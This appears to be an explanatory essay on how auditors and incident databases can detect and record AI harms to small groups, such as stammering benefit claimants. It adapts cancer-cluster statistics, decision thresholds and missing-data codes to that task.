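The investigator may also have no access to the system, for instance if a supplier sells it only to government agencies. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access for investigators, including to old versions. Without access, an investigator can still use the original recording and transcript to prove that the system made an error on a particular day, but can't tell whether it would make the same error now.

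### What cancer investigations have found

*Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 investigations that state and federal agencies had carried out since 1990 after residents raised concerns. The investigations covered 567 types or categories of cancer, and the agencies confirmed an excess in 72 of them (13%). They linked three of these excesses to a suspected exposure, and only one had a clear cause. That one was in the area around Charleston, South Carolina, where 12 of 19 people with cancer of the lining of the lungs had worked at a naval shipyard. Doctors already knew that shipyard workers exposed to asbestos had a raised risk of this cancer.

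EUROCAT's registries did no better at finding causes, as none of their 44 confirmed clusters had a common exposure in the registry's records. *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster* concludes from 50 years of such work that later inquiries rarely reveal a common cause if early ones don't.

These figures probably understate what an AI investigation can achieve. Many adult cancers appear decades after the exposure, when people have moved house and nobody can measure what they breathed. A garbled transcript, by contrast, has a date, a software version and perhaps a surviving recording. Goodman and colleagues generally counted an excess as confirmed only if it was statistically significant, and many of the communities were too small for a real excess to pass that test, so the 13% is not an estimate of how many concerns were justified.

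### Drawing the boundary after seeing the cases

One common error is to define the group by the cases that prompted the investigation. Goodman and colleagues compare this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a wall and then draws a target around the bullet hole.

Suppose 40 of the agency's 4,000 stammering claimants lose a benefit in a year, and an analyst notices that three of them are women over 60 from the same town. Only 30 claimants fit that description, so the women's rate is 10%, ten times the rate for all claimants who stammer. If their true risk were 1%, the chance of three or more cases among them would be about one in 300. But 4,000 claimants could form 133 groups of 30, and the chance that at least one of those groups has three or more cases is about 36%. The analyst could also have grouped people by accent or office, which would have given her more chances to find a high rate.

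Foster and colleagues warn that changing the area of interest can create a cluster or hide one. Investigators can guard against this by basing the boundary on exposure, which they can do without knowing who was harmed. For a cancer concern, the boundary might include everyone who gets water from the same supply, even if it crosses a county line. For the agency, it might include everyone whose interview went through a particular version of the software.

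If the cases themselves suggested the group, the remedy is to keep the definition fixed and test it on cases that weren't used to choose it. The analyst could follow the 30 women for another year and ignore the original three cases. If their risk is an ordinary 1%, the chance of two or more new cases is only 3.6%. If their risk is 10%, the chance is 82%. A fivefold risk would be harder to confirm, because the chance would be only 45%.

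EUROCAT's later data suggest that most clusters do not grow. Of 26 recent clusters that the registries had confirmed and decided to keep watching, only three grew. Fifteen stayed the same, five were no longer significant and three were not checked because their registries did not take part the next year. One of the three that grew, a cluster of clubfoot, went from six cases to 72. Nobody gave the new cases in the other two special attention because of delays in the data.

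Waiting for later data also leaves people exposed to a harm that may be real. With an AI system, the analyst may not have to wait, because she can test the signal on any data she hasn't yet examined. She could use last year's recordings, results from another agency with the same software, or new test interviews with members of the group.

### Results that are not significant

"Not statistically significant", the phrase London's police used of their ten false alerts, means that chance could plausibly explain a difference. It doesn't mean that there is no difference. Cancer investigators compare the observed number of cases with the expected number, and Foster and colleagues give a formula for the 95% confidence interval around that ratio:

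**interval = (√observed cases ± 0.98)² ÷ expected cases**

If an auditor rechecks 200 claims, expects two wrongful refusals and finds four, the ratio of observed to expected refusals is 2, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.4. This result is compatible with equal treatment, but also with a system that harms the group at four times the ordinary rate.

How much a non-significant result should reassure an auditor depends on the test's power. With an alarm threshold of six cases, the power to detect a doubled rate is only 21%. Suppose the auditor initially considers a doubled rate and an ordinary one equally likely. If she learns only that the number of cases did not reach the threshold, the probability of a doubled rate falls from 50% to 44%. With 2,000 claims and a power of 97%, the same result would reduce it to about 3%.

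To support a finding of equal treatment, the auditor has to choose the largest difference she would tolerate and show that the data exclude anything bigger. If she would accept a rate up to 1.5 times the ordinary one, the upper end of the interval must be below 1.5. That takes about 20 expected cases, or 2,000 claims, even if the observed number matches the expected one. With 300 claims and the three cases she expected, the upper end would be about 2.5.

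Foster and colleagues therefore advise against deciding whether to continue an investigation on significance alone. They suggest calculating the test's power in advance to see whether it is worth running. If it isn't, the auditor can study each case in detail and look for common features.

### When to act

An agency can't always wait until it is sure. If it acts and the harm turns out not to exist, it bears the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing and the harm is real, people bear the cost of a missed harm. With *p* as the probability that the harm is real, the expected cost of acting needlessly is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is *p* × the cost of a missed harm. Acting is better when the second is larger, which gives the rule

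**act if *p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed harm)**

Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 ÷ (1 + 4) is 20%.

Suppose the agency suspects that its software is costing 1% of stammering claimants a benefit worth £3,000 each. It could have a clerk listen to the recording before it refuses any of these claims. Three months of checks would cost £2,000, at £20 for each of 100 refusals. If the fault is real, the checks would prevent ten claimants from losing a total of £30,000. The cost of missing the harm is therefore £28,000, which is the £30,000 loss minus the £2,000 the checks would have cost.

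The other option is to have people transcribe all 4,000 interviews for a year, under a £90,000 contract that the agency can't cancel. If the fault is real, this would save 40 claimants a total of £120,000, so the net cost of missing the fault is £30,000.

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed harm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check refusals for three months | £2,000 | £28,000 | 7% |
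| Human transcription for a year | £90,000 | £30,000 | 75% |

If the probability that the fault is real is 44%, the agency should start checking refusals but not sign the contract. The checks will also help show whether the fault is real. If it is, clerks should find about ten wrongful refusals in three months. Finding none would almost rule out the fault, while finding nine or ten would make the case for the contract much stronger.

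The probability in the rule has to come from a Bayesian calculation or an explicit judgement, not from a p-value. Deciding how much worse it is to miss a harm than to raise a false alarm also takes judgement, and people will disagree about it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* deals with this by using thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times as bad. An agency could also try a range of thresholds and see whether its decision changes.

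The rule can also work against small groups when a remedy has a fixed cost. Suppose the supplier would charge £50,000 to correct the software. If 4,000 claimants lose a total of £120,000 a year, the correction is worth buying when the probability of harm is above 42%. In a group of 300, three people lose a total of £9,000 a year, so on a one-year calculation the correction isn't worth buying even if the harm is certain. Checking refusals avoids this problem because it costs less for a smaller group. An agency that accepts a duty to treat claimants equally has to put a value on that duty, or decide that some harms require a remedy regardless of the calculation.

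### Looser thresholds for small groups

Applying the same false-alarm limit to every group protects small groups less, because tests of small groups have less power to detect real harms. Some argue for a looser threshold for these groups, since their members suffer the harms that go undetected. Others reply that the extra false alarms will waste effort and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

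Both effects are large. Suppose auditors check 200 claims from each of 100 groups, and the system's harm rate is 2% in ten of the groups and the ordinary 1% in the rest.

| Cases needed to raise the alarm | Harmed groups flagged, out of 10 | Other groups flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 12.9 |

Lowering the threshold from six cases to four finds nearly three times as many harmed groups, but more than two-thirds of the flags are then false. Each false flag takes investigators' time and may mean more questions for the same few members of a small community. It could also lead an agency to withdraw a tool that works well for them. Officials who repeatedly follow up flags and find nothing may read later ones less carefully.

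Epidemiologists have had a similar argument. Dolk and colleagues recount that Kenneth Rothman opposed health authorities pursuing clusters, because most are due to chance and the exceptions are hard to recognise. EUROCAT's experience partly counters this view. Its searches never flagged more than 34 clusters in a year, across as many as 18 registries, and Dolk and colleagues conclude that false positives did not overwhelm the system. But EUROCAT used the customary 5% limit for each test, so its record doesn't show that a much looser limit would be manageable.

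The decision rule could reconcile much of the disagreement because it sets a different threshold for each response. Four cases where the auditor expected two may justify listening to some recordings, but not a public accusation of discrimination. The AI Act treats serious incidents similarly. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a provider's reporting deadline starts once the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider can send an incomplete report first and must investigate afterwards.

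An accurately worded early warning will also do less damage to the credibility of later ones. An agency that announces "four cases where we expected two, and we are checking the recordings" has little to retract if the checks find nothing. The danger for the group is that the agency keeps checking and never acts. The agency should therefore set in advance a date for its decision and the finding that would trigger the more expensive remedy.

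## Recording missing evidence in an incident database

An investigation can end without an answer, and many small groups never get an investigation. Unless an incident database records which of these happened, an analyst who later finds a blank or a zero will have to guess what it means.

### Five reasons for an empty field

Suppose five regions use the same transcription software for benefit interviews, and each has 1,000 claimants who stammer. None of the regions reports any wrongful refusals to a shared database, but their reasons differ.

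| Entry | Meaning | Situation in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and none found | Somebody completed a search and found no cases | An auditor checked 300 random interviews and found no wrongful refusals |
| Searched but inconclusive | Somebody found possible cases that nobody can confirm or rule out | An auditor found two suspicious refusals, but the agency had deleted the recordings |
| Not searched | Nobody looked | There has been no audit, and there is no reporting scheme |
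| Group not recorded | The source has cases but does not show who belongs to the group | The agency upheld 90 complaints about transcripts, but its form has no question about stammering |
| Withheld | Somebody has the information and has decided not to release it | The agency hides every count from one to ten, including this one |

If the database stores all five as zero, an analyst will see no cases among 5,000 claimants and, by the rule of three, put the harm rate below 0.06%. But the only search with a clear result covered 300 claimants in one region, which supports an upper limit of about 1% there. If the last region's rule allows true zeros to be shown, as Medicare's does, its hidden count is at least one, so the total can't be zero.

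Leaving unknown values blank is little better, because spreadsheet programs usually skip blanks when calculating an average. If only one of five regions was audited and its value is zero, the average for all five will also be zero.

Each entry also calls for a different next step. The agency that deleted its recordings should keep future recordings longer, and the agency with 90 complaints should add a question to its form. When a count is withheld, an analyst can ask for a range or for supervised access.

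Medical databases already make similar distinctions. ICH, an international body of medicines regulators and drug companies, has a standard for drug-safety reports (ICH, 2013) with one code for a question the patient could not answer and another for a question nobody asked. It also has a code for information the sender is withholding, and a default code from which readers should infer nothing. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, adds a code for people who declined to answer and one for source systems that can't hold the item, which is close to "group not recorded".

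HL7 warns that marking information as withheld can itself breach confidentiality. If a town has three stammering claimants and the agency publishes true zeros, readers can infer from the entry "withheld" that at least one of the three lost a benefit. The agency can prevent this by withholding some true zeros as well.

### A sample record

An entry of "none found" means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly someone searched. The sample record below therefore lists each source separately. It covers a region with 2,000 claimants who stammer, 500 of whom have told the agency that they do.

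| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Among claimants who stammer and whose interviews the system transcribed in 2025, how many did the agency wrongly refuse because of a garbled transcript? |
| Exposure | About 2,000 claimants, estimated from a survey. The agency can identify 500 of them |
| Incident database | **Searched and none found.** English search terms, January 2026 |
| Reports expected there | 0.1 if the system harmed 1% of the group, assuming that 5% of harmed people report and 10% of reports reach the database |
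| Refusals among the 500 | **Searched but inconclusive.** An auditor checked all 40 refusals. The transcripts were correct in 37, and the recordings of the other three no longer exist |
| Complaints to the agency | **Group not recorded.** There were 14 complaints about transcripts, but the form has no question about stammering |
| Advice centres' case files | **Not searched** |
| Appeal tribunal | **Withheld.** The files are confidential |
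| What follows | The agency wrongly refused between zero and three of the 500 claimants it can identify. The evidence supports no estimate for the other 1,500 |
| Next step | Ask two advice centres to check their files, and add a question about stammering to the complaint form |

The conclusion does not rely on the lack of reports in the incident database, because the database would be empty about nine times in ten even if the harm rate were 1%. It also applies only to the 500, because claimants who tell the agency about a stammer may get more time to answer, and the software may then make fewer mistakes with them.

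The assumed reporting and capture rates appear next to the expected count so a reader who disagrees with the rates can recalculate the count. Readers could not do this if the field contained only "none found".

### Evidence tiers and abstention

A record should also show how reliable each estimate is. Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of harm and exposure into four tiers by their supporting evidence.

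| Tier | Method | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the figure from an authoritative source | Crashes reported to the US road safety regulator by companies with self-driving vehicles: 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Miles that self-driving vehicles drove in the US: about 57 million and 187 million, from industry estimates and company announcements |
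| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, for which the paper recommends asking experts |
| 4 | Abstain | Data breaches at large financial firms caused by AI-assisted attacks |

A conclusion is only as reliable as the least reliable data behind it. Crashes per million miles fell from more than nine to about five and a half, but the paper reports only medium confidence in this trend because the mileage is a Tier 2 estimate.

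Wrongful arrests show why an analyst might need Tier 3. The AI Incident Database had six matching entries for 2022, involving six people, and six for 2024, involving between 15 and 71 people. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented just ten cases in total by the end of 2024. Federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023. State and local police run most searches, but nobody has a full count of the ones they run. Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate the number of wrongful arrests from these figures and left the trend unclassified.

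Under their rule, an analyst should abstain if experts can't agree or if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. They treat abstention as a finding because it shows where somebody needs to collect data.

This rule works badly for very small groups. In a group of 60, a range from one person harmed to all 60 spans less than two orders of magnitude, so an analyst who knows only that somebody was harmed could still publish an estimate. A better rule for small groups would be to abstain when the range includes both a rate that needs no response and a rate that needs an urgent response.

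The paper's software for searching incident databases reports a trend only if it finds at least three full matches in each period, and otherwise abstains. If an analyst expects one recorded report a year from stammering claimants, the software will abstain more than 99% of the time. Even if the harm rate were five times as high, it would abstain in nearly a quarter of comparisons. Under this rule, it should also have abstained on the chatbot and self-harm question, because it found only two matches for 2024. The paper still cites the rise in recorded cases as consistent with its own estimate.

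Small groups will therefore account for many of the abstentions, so a database that leaves abstentions out of its published results hides these groups again. Declining to make an estimate doesn't rule out taking a precaution that takes little effort.

### Recorded cases as a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of cases in an incident database as a "hard lower bound" on the true amount of harm, so their simulation can discard any estimate below it.

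This is correct only if every recorded case is real, distinct and relevant to the question. The OECD monitor's 77 chatbot matches for 2025 don't meet these conditions, because most were duplicates or general stories. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year, and the software calculated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm from them. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were safety tests. Nearly all of the calculated cases came from two entries, one about OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and one about chatbot characters that promote harm.

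The paper acknowledges such overcounting but argues that so much harm goes unreported that the catalogues still provide a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is plausible when millions of people are affected. But if a system has harmed one person in a group of 60, two entries about her already exceed the true number. It would be safer for a database to count reports, distinct people and confirmed cases separately, and to use only the number of distinct people with confirmed cases as the lower bound.

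### When a group's reporting changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. If one in ten harmed people reports every year, twice as much harm produces twice as many reports. More generally,

**change in recorded reports = change in harm × change in reporting rate × change in capture rate**

where each change is the later value divided by the earlier one. The biases cancel if the reporting and capture rates both stay the same. The table tests the argument on complaints to the benefits agency from its 4,000 stammering claimants, assuming that the agency records every complaint.

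| What happens | People harmed | Reporting rate | Complaints | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm doubles | 40 → 80 | 10% → 10% | 4 → 8 | Doubles, correctly |
| The harm halves during an outreach campaign | 40 → 20 | 10% → 40% | 4 → 8 | Doubles |
| The harm doubles while claimants lose trust in the agency | 40 → 80 | 10% → 5% | 4 → 4 | No change |
| The harm doubles, and four people complain by mistake each year | 40 → 80 | 10% → 10% | 8 → 12 | Rises by half |

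The last row shows that even a stable error may not cancel out of the comparison. A constant reporting rate cancels because it multiplies the number of cases, but a constant number of mistaken complaints is added to that number instead.

The paper's argument assumes a fixed measurement protocol. An analyst could meet this condition by searching the same complaints with the same terms in both years and still be misled by an outreach campaign or a loss of trust, because these change how claimants behave. Checking the overall number of complaints wouldn't help either. The agency's million other claimants send about 1,000 complaints a year about garbled transcripts, so four more would raise the total by 0.4%.

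Chance can also create an apparent trend. If the agency expects four complaints every year and nothing changes, the number still has a 44% chance of at least doubling or falling by at least half from one year to the next.

An analyst who can put an upper limit on how much reporting might have changed can still reach some conclusions. If the reporting rate could have tripled, only a more than threefold rise in complaints shows that the harm has grown. The paper's simulation would not necessarily allow for a tripling. In the chatbot study, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each year's harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, which, applied to complaints, allows for an error of a factor of about 2.7 in the year-to-year change. To help analysts choose a realistic factor, the database should record the date of anything likely to affect reporting, such as an outreach campaign or a new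 complaint form.

### How editors handle uncertain incidents

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Its entries are allegations, so counting them does not give the number of proven harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on seven years of work and more than 750 incidents to describe what makes incidents hard to record.

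Some missing facts are known to the company involved but unavailable to the database's editors, who work mostly from news reports. Others are unattainable because nobody can recover them, for instance if the system's logs were destroyed. Paeth and colleagues think that whether the harm would have happened without the AI system may also be unattainable, and they conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. A database could usefully record whether each missing fact is unavailable or unattainable, so that analysts know which facts they can request and which they should stop waiting for.

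The number of incidents can also be unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and that an editor could record one incident or one for each family. This choice can determine whether a small group meets a three-match minimum. If an editor combines 20 families into one entry, the group will fall short.

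The database's core editing method does not explicitly deal with uncertainty, but an optional classification of technical causes does. Annotators mark each judgement as "known" or "potential" and record the supporting text and their reasons, so other experts can later upgrade or downgrade it. Only 188 incidents had this classification when Paeth and colleagues wrote, and it covers the system's goals, methods and failures, not the identity of the people harmed.

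### How catalogues record who was harmed

The AI Incident Database labels the parties that each incident allegedly harmed, and many of these labels overlap. Its *minority groups* label covers incidents from racial photo filters to predictive policing in Chicago. The two incidents labeled *underrepresented groups* are also labeled *minority groups*, as are the two labeled *minorities*, although the database may since have merged *minorities* and *minority groups*. It also has separate labels for *women* and *women and girls*.

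The Chicago incident alone has at least seven labels for harmed parties, including "Black people", "Black Chicago residents" and "communities of color". A search for only one of these labels will miss incidents, and adding up the incidents under each label will count some of them several times.

Some labels are specific enough for a small population. An incident about violent AI-generated images, for example, has the labels "Navajo people" and "Sikh people". But if another incident lacks the label "Navajo people", a reader can't tell whether it harmed no Navajo people or the editor had no information about them. An explicit entry for "group not recorded" would distinguish the two cases. Linking the labels in a hierarchy would solve the problem of overlapping labels, because a search for "minority groups" could then include every narrower label and count each incident once.

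Optional questions in the AI Incident Database cover whether an incident disproportionately affected or targeted a minor. Paeth and colleagues report that 214 incidents had been classified under the scheme that includes these questions. The OECD monitor's fixed list of affected stakeholders avoids synonyms but leaves out many groups.

A field is also of limited use if it is missing from the downloaded data. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) reports that in August 2024 the OECD's stakeholder field was available through the search page but not in the bulk download.

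Automated classification can fill in missing fields with little effort, but it may record missing information as a finding. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker that uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the tracker can give an incident the lowest rating for psychological harm simply because the news story doesn't mention the victim's mental health. The default code for missing information in drug-safety reports is safer because it means that readers should infer nothing from the gap.

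Rating an incident as one when its story doesn't discuss a type of harm can greatly lower a group's average. Suppose ten incidents harmed members of a small group, and only two of the stories discuss psychological harm. If those two incidents get a four out of five and the other eight get a one, the average is 1.6, and the group appears to have suffered little psychological harm.

MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and describes the resulting patterns as indicative. But even perfect agreement on what an article contains would not reveal what the journalist left out.

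Mengesha and colleagues' software has similar limitations. It normally reads only an incident's title, short description and named parties, so it would miss a stammer that only the full article mentions. It also records "indeterminate" both when a report is ambiguous and when its requests to the language model keep failing, so the label doesn't show whether the report was actually searched.

Its developers compared its answers with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On the chatbot question, pairs of humans averaged 0.87 on whether the specified harm had occurred, but only 0.51 on whether the incident involved the right subject. The software's agreement with the humans was 0.83 on harm and 0.41 on subject. The subject was a type of conversation, and deciding whether a victim belonged to a particular small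 group could be even harder.

### Who appears in the catalogues

Richards and colleagues emphasise that their counts of harmed groups describe the AI Incident Database and are not representative of AI harm in general. The same applies to other studies of the catalogues, which can show whom the recorded incidents harmed but not how often each group is harmed.

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, used a language model to read 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the database. They identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities, with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was up to three times as high for certain combinations of identities, namely adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

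This is good evidence that a catalogue with separate fields for race, gender and age would miss patterns. It is weaker evidence about risk, because political elites attract far more press coverage than most people.

The accuracy figure is also less reassuring for small groups. If 2% of the 1,513 subjects have a wrong identity, that is about 30 mistakes. They would barely change the results for women, but a few of them could outnumber the real cases in a group that appears only five times. Even an accurate reading of a report also can't recover an identity that the reporter never mentioned.

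*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 child-related incidents, 1,143 of which came from the OECD monitor. None includes a child's own account. The study records the type of harm and the failure behind it, but not whether the person harmed was a child using the system, a child it depicted or a caregiver. The distinction matters in cases like one in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so a database that records only users would leave them out.

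The study also shows how a zero can result from a coding rule. Fourteen of its categories of individual harm, including stigmatisation and marginalisation, have no incidents. Coders could assign each incident only one individual harm, so a harm that usually accompanies a more serious one might never be counted. For example, a girl shown in a fake nude image may well suffer stigma, but coders recorded the harm as sexualisation.

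*Safe by Benchmark* proposes mandatory reporting with fields for the child's age band, the setting, whether the system depicted the child and whether the child used it. A scheme for people who stammer would need different fields. Recording whether the affected person used the system would also be useful for benefit claimants, who don't operate the software.

Even workers, a large population, are hard to find in the catalogues. Ledford searched the OECD monitor for US incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600 that listed workers as affected. The monitor classified the harm as a future threat in 35% of them, compared with 25% of all its incidents. The worker category also included both people whose jobs AI might replace and people who build AI systems.

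The AI Incident Database had no filter for incidents involving workers. Ledford searched the news reports behind its 721 incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace", then read the results and kept 57 incidents. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. Ledford concluded that neither this database nor the other catalogue examined was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers. Someone looking for incidents involving people with a rare disability would have the same difficulties, with fewer articles to search and less chance that a journalist had mentioned the disability.

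### Whether to admit weak reports

A database that accepted only well-documented incidents would lose many of the reports from small groups. A claimant with a refusal letter may have no recording, no record of the software version and no journalist to investigate. Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty should not deter incident reporting, just as it has not deterred reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. A weak report can also lead an investigator to a fault she can reproduce, and the original evidence then matters much less.

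However, false entries do more damage in a small group. Suppose a database has four confirmed cases from a group and receives 20 weak reports, of which six are true. The correct total is ten. Rejecting all the weak reports gives a total of four, and adding them all to the confirmed cases gives 24. A false entry may also accuse a named company of something it did not do.

I think the database should include weak reports but keep them out of its main count. In the example, it would show four confirmed cases and 20 unconfirmed reports, so a reader would know the total is between four and 24. *Safe by Benchmark* similarly kept 112 incidents in its dataset but excluded them from its counts of individual harms because the evidence did not support any category of such harm.

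The main weakness of this approach is that warnings get lost. A journalist may quote the combined total, or a language model may process every entry regardless of status. The database can reduce this risk by including the status in every download and leaving unconfirmed reports out of the default total. Coders may also disagree about which reports need a warning. In *Safe by Benchmark*, two coders who flagged incidents where harm was plausible but unconfirmed had a kappa of only 0.58. Recording the specific reason, such as "no recording" or "one anonymous source", would be more useful than a general label like "low confidence" because another editor could check the reason.

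An incident database should still set a minimum standard for admitting reports. EU drug-safety reports must contain at least one detail showing that a patient exists, and a code meaning "unknown" doesn't count, according to a software vendor's help page, *The EMA created a specification document*. An AI incident database could similarly require evidence of an identifiable person or event and allow gaps in the rest of the form.

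Requiring people to identify themselves when they report a harm could exclude those who are afraid of being recognised, which is a particular danger in a small group. A community organisation could keep the person's name and confirm to the database's editors that she exists and has not reported the same harm twice. If an editor later finds that a report is false, the database should keep it with the status "rejected" and the reason, so that nobody accepts the same story as a new case.
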